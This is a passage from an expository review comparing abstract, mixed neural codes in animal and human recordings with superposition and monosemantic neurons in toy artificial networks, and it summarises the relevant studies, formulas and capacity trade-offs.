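The value of 0.70, where chance is 0.5, comes from noisy single trials, and noise lowers the accuracy for every dichotomy, so comparing it with the value for a perfectly disentangled code is more informative. Bernardi and colleagues built such a code by placing eight artificial conditions at the corners of a box and adjusting its edges until context, value and action generalized as well as in the recordings. They repeated this 100 times for each area, and the box's shattering dimensionality was lower than the recorded value every time. The real codes therefore allowed more divisions of the conditions than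 a disentangled code with the same generalization.

Information can also be easy to read without being abstract. After the image appeared, a readout could identify the context from dorsolateral prefrontal activity about 90% of the time, but it generalized no better than chance. Choosing an action requires combining the context and the image nonlinearly, which could explain why the context stopped being abstract then. The decision happened too quickly for the researchers to test this directly.

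Generalization for context was also worse on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. It fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding of context fell by an average of 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same order, but these estimates were about three times as uncertain and the changes were not significant. This is only limited evidence that the monkeys still knew the context but represented it in a less useful format. It's quite possible that less information about the context was available on error trials.

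A further limitation is that the held-out conditions were new only to the readout. The monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times and could in principle have solved the task with a large look-up table of trial sequences, without an abstract representation of context.

Courellis and colleagues have since followed such a representation as it emerged in people (*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, 2024; outlined in *The shape of our thoughts*, a post about the study). Seventeen patients with electrodes implanted to monitor epilepsy learned which button went with each image and whether it earned 5 or 25 cents. As in the monkeys' task, the answers depended on a hidden context. The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas.

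The patients' hippocampus represented both the context and the images in an abstract format only when they could infer the new answers after a switch. This format appeared whether patients had worked out the rules through practice or been told them. A few sentences of instruction could therefore reorganize the patients' neural code into a format that the monkeys acquired through long training.

The team found the effect in the hippocampus but not in the other areas they monitored, whereas the monkeys also had abstract codes in two frontal areas. Only the monkeys had practised extensively, so the difference may come from training rather than species.

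### Abstraction in trained networks

Artificial networks can develop the same kind of geometry. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8. The network had to report each digit's parity (odd or even) and magnitude (whether it was larger than 4). Neither division follows from the digits' shapes, since a 1 looks no more like a 3 than like a 2.

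Eight digits also have 35 balanced dichotomies. In the second hidden layer, only parity and magnitude, the two the network needed, generalized significantly better than they would have for randomly placed points. These two had become abstract, but a readout could still decode the other 33, and shattering dimensionality was 0.96.

The network was trained only to reduce the error in its outputs, without the penalties that researchers use to disentangle generative models. It learned an abstract representation even though the task did not require one. A layer with an unrelated pattern for each of the eight digits would also have let the output units compute parity and magnitude.

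The result was less reliable in networks trained by reinforcement learning on a simulation of the monkeys' task. In a considerable fraction of runs, the last layer came to represent the context in an abstract format, even though the context appeared in neither the inputs nor the outputs.

The representations a network forms seem to depend heavily on what it has to learn. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, trained feedforward networks on several tasks at once. Abstract representations emerged with both supervised and reinforcement learning, and they let the networks learn new tasks from few examples. By contrast, Wójcik and colleagues trained networks on a single XOR rule, and those networks kept only the XOR combination.

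A network that only ever has to report XOR can discard colour and shape as soon as it has combined them. If many tasks depend on the same few variables in different ways, a layer that keeps each variable readable can serve them all. Ostojic and Fusi describe a code that keeps only what a single output needs as the opposite extreme from random patterns, with excellent generalization but very little flexibility. Disentangled codes lie between these extremes.

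A model trained on many tasks might therefore develop clean directions for its features without any special constraint. This would help people who look for directions in activity space. It wouldn't make individual neurons monosemantic, because these measures don't depend on the neuron axes.

### Two values at the same time

The codes discussed so far had to represent only one condition at a time. Perfect disentanglement becomes a problem when a code has to represent two things at once. Suppose a monkey sees one gamble on the left of a screen and another on the right. It has to know which value belongs to which side. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

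Suppose the left offer has value p and the right offer has value q. Activity changes with the left value along a direction **u** and with the right value along a direction **v**, so the population's activity is p**u** + q**v**. If **u** and **v** are the same, the activity depends only on p + q, and a good offer on the left with a bad one on the right produces the same pattern as the reverse.

If the directions that encode the values of the left and right offers differ at all, a linear readout can recover both values when there is no noise. When there is noise, it makes the fewest errors if the directions are at right angles. But then a readout that has learned value only from left offers doesn't respond to changes in the value of the right offer, so it would have to learn the value of right offers from scratch.

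*Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) examined this trade-off in six macaques that chose between two such gambles. The paper treats the neural responses to high and low offers on each side as four points and describes their arrangement with two distances. The linear distance is the length of a rectangle's side along the value axis, and the nonlinear distance is how far the four points deviate from that rectangle. The nonlinear distance corresponds to the strength of the third neuron in the earlier calculation.

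In their theory, how often a readout attaches values to the wrong sides depends only on the nonlinear distance. Generalization errors become rarer as the linear distance grows and more common as the nonlinear distance grows. A population can keep both kinds of error low if it has enough activity to make both distances large compared with the noise.

The recordings covered 929 neurons in five reward-related areas. In every area, the directions for left and right value were further apart than noise alone could explain. They also overlapped significantly in every area except the posterior cingulate cortex. Three frontal areas balanced generalization and binding almost evenly. The ventral striatum favoured generalization and showed no significant nonlinear distance, while the posterior cingulate cortex favoured binding. Only 10–19% of the neurons in each area had responses best described by a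 nonlinear interaction of value and position.

A readout trained on left offers and tested on right ones made almost exactly as many errors as the theory predicted. The binding error rates are only predictions, though the monkeys' behaviour gives them some indirect support. When they chose the worse offer, activity in two of the three areas with enough data had shifted towards the pattern for the opposite arrangement of values. One of those two areas had only two recording sessions.

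According to the theory, the range of codes with few errors of both kinds also shrinks as the number of features, or of values per feature, grows. These recordings involved only two sides and two levels of value, which is about the easiest possible case, so they can't establish that a code with thousands of features could have nearly all of both advantages.

The human hippocampus seems to use a similar compromise to encode position in space, which is a somewhat richer test. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who steered an avatar with a joystick to catch fleeing prey. About 30% of the neurons tracked the avatar's position, 26% tracked the prey that the patient caught and 19% tracked a second prey. Many neurons tracked more than one, and they did not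 form separate groups for each.

The population nevertheless encoded the positions largely separately. Ten directions that captured 71% of the variance in the avatar's maps captured only 12% of the variance in the maps of the caught prey. Some structure was shared, since a readout trained to report whether the avatar was on the left or right was 73% accurate for the caught prey. For the other prey, it was only 32% accurate, well below chance, because the relevant direction was reversed. Chericoni and colleagues count this as generalization, which is fair if the question is only whether the codes share an axis, but a circuit that reused the readout would have to reverse its output for the other prey.

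### Generalist neurons in the cortex

None of these codes relied on monosemantic neurons. Bernardi and colleagues rarely found neurons that responded to a single variable, and the few they found did not contribute disproportionately to the abstract representations. A much broader survey of the mouse cortex suggests that this is normal.

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions while mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, its licking and the outcome. They then tested whether the neurons in each region fell into groups with similar response profiles more than would be expected from a single distribution without groups. Only primary sensory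 areas had such groups. When the researchers pooled neurons from different regions, they did find groups, which reflected the large-scale organization of the brain.

Grouping limits dimensionality, since identical neurons together add only one dimension. Consistent with this, the number of directions with substantial variance increased from sensory to cognitive regions, where responses were more diverse. But shattering dimensionality was above 90% of its maximum in every region. Specialisation in the sensory areas seems to have reduced it very little, at least in a task this simple. Neurons within a group were similar but not identical, and a linear readout can use even weak differences when noise is low.

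Whether neurons form groups isn't quite the same question as whether they are monosemantic. All the neurons in a group could respond to the same mixture of variables, and a population without groups could contain a few neurons that respond to only one. Fusi, one of the study's senior authors, describes specialised neurons as "the exceptions" in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the Zuckerman Institute's announcement of the study's 2026 publication in *Nature*. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, he and his colleagues also say that neurons might be more selective in emotional, real-world situations.

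Mixing in the brain could have causes that have little to do with computation. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped produce the mouse recordings, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to organize because its axons don't need precise targets. Engineers who train artificial networks don't face this wiring problem.

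## Networks that hold more features than they have dimensions

The recordings in the last two sections involved far more neurons than variables, whereas a large language model has more features than neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) estimate that such models have at least hundreds of millions of features, and argue that giving each one its own neuron would make the models far larger. Superposition is the usual explanation of how so many features fit.

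### A network with a narrow middle

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list x of n numbers, each the value of one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list through m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then restore it:

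- h = Wx compresses the features. Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i.
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) reads them back, where b contains one adjustable offset per feature.

Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all features j, plus the offset. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, only feature i contributes to this sum. But m dimensions can hold only m such directions, so any further feature causes interference.

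Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, training gave the same result as long as features were common. As the team made features rarer, the trained networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. For example, a network with five features and two dimensions kept two features at right angles when features were common, but kept all five when they were rare, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

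The ReLU turns negative interference into zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature. A negative offset can also remove small positive interference, but it shrinks the true signals too. Both methods work best when only one feature is active, which happens more often when features are rarer.

This network has no activation function in its middle layer, so the team also tried a version with a ReLU there. Features then lined up with neurons, and the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as features became rarer. Some networks had both kinds of neuron.

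### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's share of the layer with its capacity:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The numerator is the fourth power of the length of the feature's direction. The denominator is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has capacity 1, and a dropped feature has capacity 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most m.

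Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity "feature dimensionality". In their trained networks, it clustered at a few values: 1/2 for pairs of opposite directions, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons.

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total divided among features. The loss is lowest when moving a little capacity from one feature to another no longer reduces it. The most important features then get a full dimension each, the least important get nothing, and only those in between share dimensions. In a network they could solve exactly, whose neurons square their inputs, sharing lowers the loss only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. For a variable with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance. It is high for variables that are usually zero and occasionally large.

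A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then equally likely to be +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1/p. Such features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, which means they are active less than a third of the time. If they are active 1% of the time, then under the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues, every feature above some threshold of importance gets a full dimension, those about 50 times less important get none, and those in between share dimensions.

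### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, a layer with one dimension and two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the features have opposite directions, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the layer holds h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature has a squared overlap of 1 with itself and 1 with the other, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

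A ReLU readout estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). These estimates are exact if at most one feature is present. If both are present, they cancel, and both estimates are wrongly zero. This happens with probability p², and each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance.

A linear readout can't distinguish a rise in f₁ from a fall in f₂, whatever its weight and offset. Because both features contribute equally to the variance of h, the best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

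Without superposition, the layer could store f₁ perfectly and always guess the average value for f₂. The total squared error would then be p(1 − p), compared with 2p² for the shared code and the ReLU readout:

| How often each feature is present | Explained by ReLU readout | Explained by linear readout | Error if both share | Error if one is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
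| 1 in 5 | 75% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

Sharing is better when p is below 1/3. There is no benefit with a linear readout, because half of each feature adds up to the one feature that the layer could have stored without sharing. The argument for sharing therefore depends on a nonlinear readout, unlike the argument for mixing in the monkey recordings, which depended on a linear one.

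### What a layer loses and gains without superposition

If every stored feature must have a capacity of 1, a layer of m dimensions can store at most m features. It drops the rest, starting with those that do the least to reduce the loss. These include features that rarely occur but matter a lot when they do. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably each appear far less than once per million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). A model without superposition would have to give such a person a whole dimension or not represent them at all.

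Penalizing the total activity of the middle layer easily removed superposition from the toy networks. This raised the loss, because the penalty worked roughly like a cut-off that eliminated features below a certain importance.

Larger models might lose less capacity than this suggests, for two reasons. First, training should settle on an amount of superposition where small changes barely affect the loss, so Elhage and colleagues expect that removing a little would hardly hurt performance. Second, they point out that models are limited by the amount of calculation rather than the number of neurons. If a model did calculations only for active neurons, splitting a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones would add almost no calculation, because the dedicated neurons would rarely be active together.

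In return, a layer without superposition has no interference. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) connect interference to a problem with steering, where researchers push a model's activity along one concept's direction and often shift other concepts too. Overlap also creates spurious connections between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these connections a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to why it gave a particular answer.

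Some features, however, overlap because they are related, not because the network has too few dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which may share a few dimensions because a model has to represent their cyclic order. Seven directions at right angles would place all the days equally far apart and lose that order.

Removing superposition might also make a network harder to attack with adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a large error. If feature i has its own dimension, an attacker can change its output only by changing feature i. With superposition, the attacker can also make many tiny changes to other features, each of which slightly changes feature i's output. If feature directions have length 1 and feature i has capacity Cᵢ, the best attack of a given size moves the output (before the ReLU) 1/√Cᵢ times as far as it would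 without overlap, so the squared error grows in proportion to 1/Cᵢ.

Experiments on the toy networks are consistent with this. Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks up to a tenth of the average size of the input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition emerged and closely followed the number of features per dimension. When they trained networks to resist attacks, superposition decreased, but it disappeared only when the training attacks were 80% as large as the input. They are cautious about extending this to real models, since there are good explanations of adversarial inputs that don't involve superposition.

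### Computing needs more neurons than storing

A useful model also has to compute new features, and that is where dedicated neurons become expensive.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features that could be positive or negative. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two dedicated neurons, so 40 monosemantic neurons can serve only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, training produced neurons that each served several features, although the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. The experiment can't show how much sharing neurons lowered the loss, because making features rarer also changes the task.

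Theorists have studied the limits of such sharing, mostly for a simpler operation, the AND of two yes-or-no features. The AND is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, like the product *ab* in the mouse example. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1).

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues consider a layer that computes the ANDs of all pairs of n features. With one monosemantic neuron per pair, this takes n(n − 1)/2 neurons. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and make it fire if at least two of them are present. Averaging all the neurons connected to both feature 3 and feature 8 then shows whether both are present. Other pairs can also activate some of these neurons, but if few features are present at once, the average stays within a small error ε of the right answer.

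They prove the following widths for a fixed limit on the number of features present at once. The symbol Õ omits constants and powers of log n.

- Õ(1/ε²) neurons are enough if each input feature arrives on its own line.
- Õ(√n/ε²) neurons are enough if the inputs are themselves in superposition.
- For a deep circuit with n features per layer, of which at most s are present at once, a network of width Õ(n^(2/3)s²) and twice the circuit's depth is enough. Every second layer cleans up the errors of the one before.

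A layer with random weights also makes all the ANDs readable, much like the random middle layer of Rosenblatt's perceptron. But the formulas can omit very large factors. Shi and colleagues point out that the first formula omits a factor of log⁸n, which is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.2 and no further constant, the formula then gives more than one neuron per pair of features.

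Adler and Shavit ask for more flexibility. Their network has to compute any chosen list of F ANDs, depending on how one sets its parameters, and both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. If at most two inputs are present at a time, they prove that:

- The parameters need at least Ω(F log F) bits. With square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter, this means at least Ω(√(F log F)) neurons per layer.
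- A network with O(√F log F) neurons per layer and O(F log² F) parameters can do it without errors.

Here Ω marks a lower bound and O an upper bound, both up to a constant factor. The first result implies that a layer of m neurons can compute at most O(m²/log m) features. Storing F features takes only O(log F) neurons, so the number of features a layer can store, unlike the number it can compute, can grow exponentially with its width.

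To get a sense of the scale, suppose a layer has 2,000 input features, which form 1,999,000 pairs, and has to compute a million of their ANDs. With all constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formulas give:

| | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the million answers | 20 | |
| Computing them, lower bound | 4,500 | 20 million |
| Computing them, Adler and Shavit's network | 20,000 | 400 million |
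| One monosemantic neuron per AND | 1 million | 2 billion, of which 2 million are not zero |

Most of the apparent waste of monosemantic neurons in the last row comes from how the weights are stored, as the number of non-zero weights shows. There are about 2 to the power of 20.5 million ways to list a million of these pairs in order, so the parameters must contain at least about 20.5 million bits to specify the right list, with or without superposition. Recording which two inputs each monosemantic neuron reads takes 21 bits per neuron, or 21 million bits in total, which is almost the minimum. Superposition therefore saves a great many neurons in this task but hardly any information. A monosemantic layer needs much more memory and computation mainly if the computer has to store and multiply all the zeros.

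Hänni and colleagues compute about n²/2 functions with roughly √n neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this does not break the lower bound, because the tasks differ. Hänni and colleagues' all-pairs network always computes the same collection of ANDs, and the choice of which ones to read happens outside the network.

These results also assume yes-or-no features, while real features may vary continuously. Adler and Shavit's construction can handle v active inputs instead of two, but its size then grows by a factor of v2ᵛ log n. For ten active inputs, v2ᵛ alone is 10,240, so the advantage over monosemantic neurons would appear only with far more functions.

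### A model that seemed to compute in superposition

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a small network in which training seemed to have found such weights. It had 50 neurons and learned to output the ReLU of each of 100 rare features. Fifty monosemantic neurons can compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the rest, for an average squared error of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it used "compressed computation" to compute all 100.

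Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. The network represented its inputs along random, nearly perpendicular directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. It also had a bypass that added the input directly to the output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, the bypass added a little of each input to the outputs for other features, and the neurons could lower the loss by correcting these errors.

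The arrangement is mathematically equivalent to a plain network with 50 neurons that has to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leaks. Bhagat and colleagues could therefore vary M separately. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat 50 monosemantic neurons on rare features. A network they had trained with leaks also fell back to that level as soon as they continued training it without leaks. With random leaks, the advantage grew with the size of the leaks up to a point, and the neurons mostly worked along the 50 directions that M amplified most.

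They could not explain the network completely. With weights they derived from M alone, the pattern of losses was the same, but the loss was higher than the trained network's. Still, the advantage disappears when the leaks are removed, so it can't come from computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both of these studies, later co-wrote *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), which describes a version of the network that probably does compute in superposition. This version has no bypass and otherwise differs only in how training measures error. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions perfectly and did not compute the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more, it computed all 100 about equally well. Every exponent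 tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had this effect.

In the network trained on fourth powers, each feature activates its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. When the researchers copied one feature's activity onto the neurons of another feature with a combination of the same size, the second feature's output was always the strongest. The network's outputs are somewhat smaller than the correct values, which limits interference. The best alternative without shared neurons had about 26 times the loss.

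So with the same 50 neurons and 100 functions, whether monosemanticity hurts performance depends on the loss. A network of monosemantic neurons does as well as the trained network under squared error, but far worse under the fourth power, because it gets half the functions completely wrong. However, the absolute-value networks shared neurons even under squared error, perhaps because they had a ReLU and an offset at each output to filter out interference, and this network has neither.

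### Superposition and the benefit of width

For language models, the practical question is how much a ban on superposition would raise loss at a given width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) approaches this question with a version of the toy model from Elhage and colleagues in which some features are much more frequent than others.

The experiment varied superposition without changing the data by using weight decay, a training technique that shrinks weights slightly at every step. With strong decay, only features that lowered the loss enough kept a nonzero vector, so the network stored about as many features as it had dimensions. To produce strong superposition, the experiment reversed the decay so that it pushed every feature's vector towards a length of 1, and the network stored nearly all the features.

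When superposition was weak, almost all of the loss came from ignored features. The loss was close to 4/3 times the sum of their frequencies, where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. How fast the loss fell with width therefore depended on the feature frequencies in the data. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and features far outnumber the m dimensions, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1).

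When superposition was strong, the loss came from interference instead. It fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, because random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If frequencies fall very steeply, the exponent changes to 2(α − 1). At equal width, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss.

For example, when α = 1.2, doubling the width halves the loss under strong superposition. Without superposition, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%, and halving the loss would take 32 times the width.

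Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with four families of open language models, treating tokens as the features. The models represented tokens in strong superposition. The width-dependent part of the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Token frequencies had an α of about 1.

The toy model's formula gives an estimate of what such a language model would lose. Suppose the model has a width of 4,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If each token needed its own dimension, the model could not represent the 46,000 least common tokens, which make up 22% of all text. Doubling the width would only reduce that share to 16%.

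This is a prediction for an extreme case, and nobody has trained a language model under exactly this restriction. Shi and colleagues caution that a matching exponent doesn't prove that interference causes the loss in real models, whose many layers do much more than store tokens. The estimate applies to the vectors that pass between a language model's layers, which have no activation function of their own. A model could keep superposition in those vectors and still have monosemantic neurons inside its layers. In some toy networks, the neurons have become monosemantic without any increase in loss.

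## Toy networks that reach the same loss with monosemantic neurons

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, one narrow layer had to hold all the features, so the network had to either share dimensions among features or drop some of them. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) added a second layer whose width they could choose freely. This layer still receives the features compressed into too few dimensions, but the network can learn to give each feature its own neuron.

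### Three tasks and a test for each neuron

The data contain 512 features. Each is absent 63 times out of 64 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so about 8 are present at once. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list of feature values f into 64 numbers, x = Pf. The network then computes:

- h = ReLU(L₁x + b), the activity of k hidden neurons, where b contains one adjustable bias per neuron.
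- y = L₂h, the output.

In most experiments k was 1,024. Jermyn and colleagues trained such networks on three tasks, all with squared error as the loss. The feature decoder is trained to recover all 512 values of f from x. The re-projector is trained to output a second random compression of f into 64 numbers. The absolute-value network receives the compressed difference between two lists of features and is trained to output the absolute value of each of the 512 differences.

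The researchers made the features themselves, so they could test every neuron against all 512. They switched on one feature at a time at full strength, then divided each neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. A neuron that responds equally to two features scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to all of them scores about 0.002. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

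### One loss, several solutions

Jermyn and colleagues trained feature decoders that differed only in the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The decoders reached practically the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another 5 had two. The remaining 4 had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

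These networks solve the task in different ways. The researchers could explain the most monosemantic ones in some detail, but not the most polysemantic ones, despite trying several kinds of analysis. They suspect that no path of equal loss connects the two kinds of solution, because the number of monosemantic neurons mostly stopped changing once the loss levelled off. If so, longer training would not turn one kind into the other.

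The results were similar when some features were much more common than others, and when the network used GeLU, a smoother activation function than ReLU. The re-projector could also end up with roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature.

### Why a negative starting bias helps

The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias filters out weak interference, as the negative offsets do in the networks of Elhage and colleagues. If a neuron reads along its own feature's direction, and the feature directions are random unit vectors, the other features present add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The neuron's own feature is present in only 1 of 64 inputs, so a weak signal is probably interference, and the best response to it is close to zero.

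The trained neurons behaved accordingly, not responding to their feature until its value reached about 0.4. When the researchers made features four times rarer, which halves the error in this calculation, this threshold dropped to about 0.3. Each ReLU can put one bend in the output, so a feature with two neurons could have a second bend, which let the network track large values more accurately.

To steer training towards monosemantic neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1, so low that no neuron was active. An inactive ReLU has zero gradient, so the network could not learn at first. Weight decay slowly pulled the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond, and the researchers switched it off for the second half of training. Learning therefore started while the biases were still negative, when only unusually strong inputs could activate a neuron. This made the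 decoders highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with a similar or slightly lower loss. A penalty on total activity could make networks about as monosemantic, but raised the loss if it was too strong.

A negative starting bias was not enough on the absolute-value task, where several networks stayed largely polysemantic unless the learning rate was high or the decay slow. The researchers think the task takes longer to learn, so the biases pass through the useful range before the neurons have specialised. The loss also varied, and was *lower* in the more monosemantic networks. These networks had 2,048 neurons, or four per feature, when two per feature are enough. On a similar task, the networks of Elhage and colleagues that shared neurons between features had fewer than one neuron per feature.

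Some networks develop monosemantic neurons without being steered toward them. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on data from 25 clusters, where a different property of the input determined the answer in each cluster. The networks received no cluster labels. Depending on the activation function, between about 10% and 42% of the active neurons met a standard much looser than 0.999: their weights aligned with a single cluster, and more than half of their activity (measured by its square) came from that cluster.

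Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, such networks can learn from far fewer examples than methods that look for one small set of directions for all clusters. The proof compares networks with other learning methods, so it does not show that a monosemantic network learns faster than a polysemantic one of the same size. But it does give one case where specialised neurons help a network learn as well as making it easier to study.

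### What the extra neurons cost

Each hidden neuron in the decoder has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, or 576 in total. A hidden layer as wide as the input, with 64 neurons, has 36,864 weights, and one with 1,024 neurons has 589,824. Computation grows in the same proportion.

Jermyn and colleagues compared networks that started with negative biases with networks of the same width that started with biases near zero:

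| Hidden neurons | Weights | Loss with a negative starting bias |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | 9,216 to 73,728 | same |
| 256 to 512 | 147,456 to 294,912 | slightly higher |
| 1,024 | 589,824 | slightly lower |

Many neurons became monosemantic even in layers with fewer neurons than features, with little or no increase in loss. But a layer needs at least 512 neurons to give every feature its own, and in practice it needed somewhat more. The researchers tentatively think that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons for its task.

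Monosemanticity requires less extra capacity than the sixteenfold increase from 64 to 1,024 neurons suggests. The loss fell as the hidden layer grew, regardless of the initial bias, and levelled off only when there were more neurons than features. A polysemantic decoder would therefore also need several hundred neurons to reach the lowest loss. The decoder with 1,024 neurons has twice the weights of one with about 512, and many of its neurons contribute little.

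The number of extra weights would be much higher if a layer had far more features than neurons to begin with. For example, giving each of 100 million features its own neuron in a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs would take 800 billion weights.

Jermyn and colleagues hoped to reduce the compute that wide layers need by removing most of their connections. They chose at random which weights to keep and held that choice fixed during training. Even modest sparsity of this kind raised the loss considerably, and a narrower layer with all its connections did better at equal compute. Random removal is a crude test, though, because it may remove the particular connections that a neuron dedicated to one feature needs.

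### The neurons that stayed polysemantic

Even the most monosemantic decoders still had a small group of highly polysemantic neurons. Counted by positive bias, there were 33 of these neurons when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128.

Together, these neurons add a small amount to each output in proportion to the feature's value. Since a weak signal could still be real, the best estimate is slightly above zero. The monosemantic neurons can't supply this correction because they don't activate when the signal is weak. The correction is almost linear, and a linear map from 64 dimensions has at most 64 independent directions, so the network gains nothing from having many more than 64 of these neurons. The linear map also explains the size of the correction. A projection that keeps 64 of 512 dimensions returns, on average, 64/512 = 0.125 of each feature, and the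 measured values were between 0.09 and 0.16.

As a group, these 65 neurons perform a simple function, even though each looks too mixed to interpret on its own. For interpretability, this may be nearly as good as having no polysemantic neurons.

### When too many features are present

The decoders also depended on features being rare. They were most monosemantic when about 16 features were present at once, a quarter of the number of input dimensions. Beyond that, monosemantic neurons became fewer and weaker, and almost none were left at about 128 features, twice the number of dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues place the change near the point where the number of features present equals the number of input dimensions, because the 64 inputs then no longer contain enough information to recover the features accurately. Adding hidden neurons could not restore that information.

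The test for monosemanticity can also miss interference, because it activates only one feature at a time. A neuron can pass and still respond when a combination of other features produces a signal similar to that of its own feature. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the neuron starts responding at 0.4, this should happen fairly regularly.

### Equal loss under squared error only

Two of the three researchers, Jermyn and Schiefer, later worked on *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which is much more pessimistic about language models. One reason is that language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

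Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predicts a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain about A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. If it fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The same example can be worked out for squared error, summed over the four predicted probabilities:

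| | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fires for A only | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Fires for A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

The two neurons give the same squared error, but the polysemantic one gives a lower cross-entropy. The difference grows with the number of features. With 1,000 features, a neuron dedicated to one feature lowers the cross-entropy only from 6.91 to 6.90, while a neuron that fires for half of them lowers it to 6.21. Squared error is 0.998 for both.

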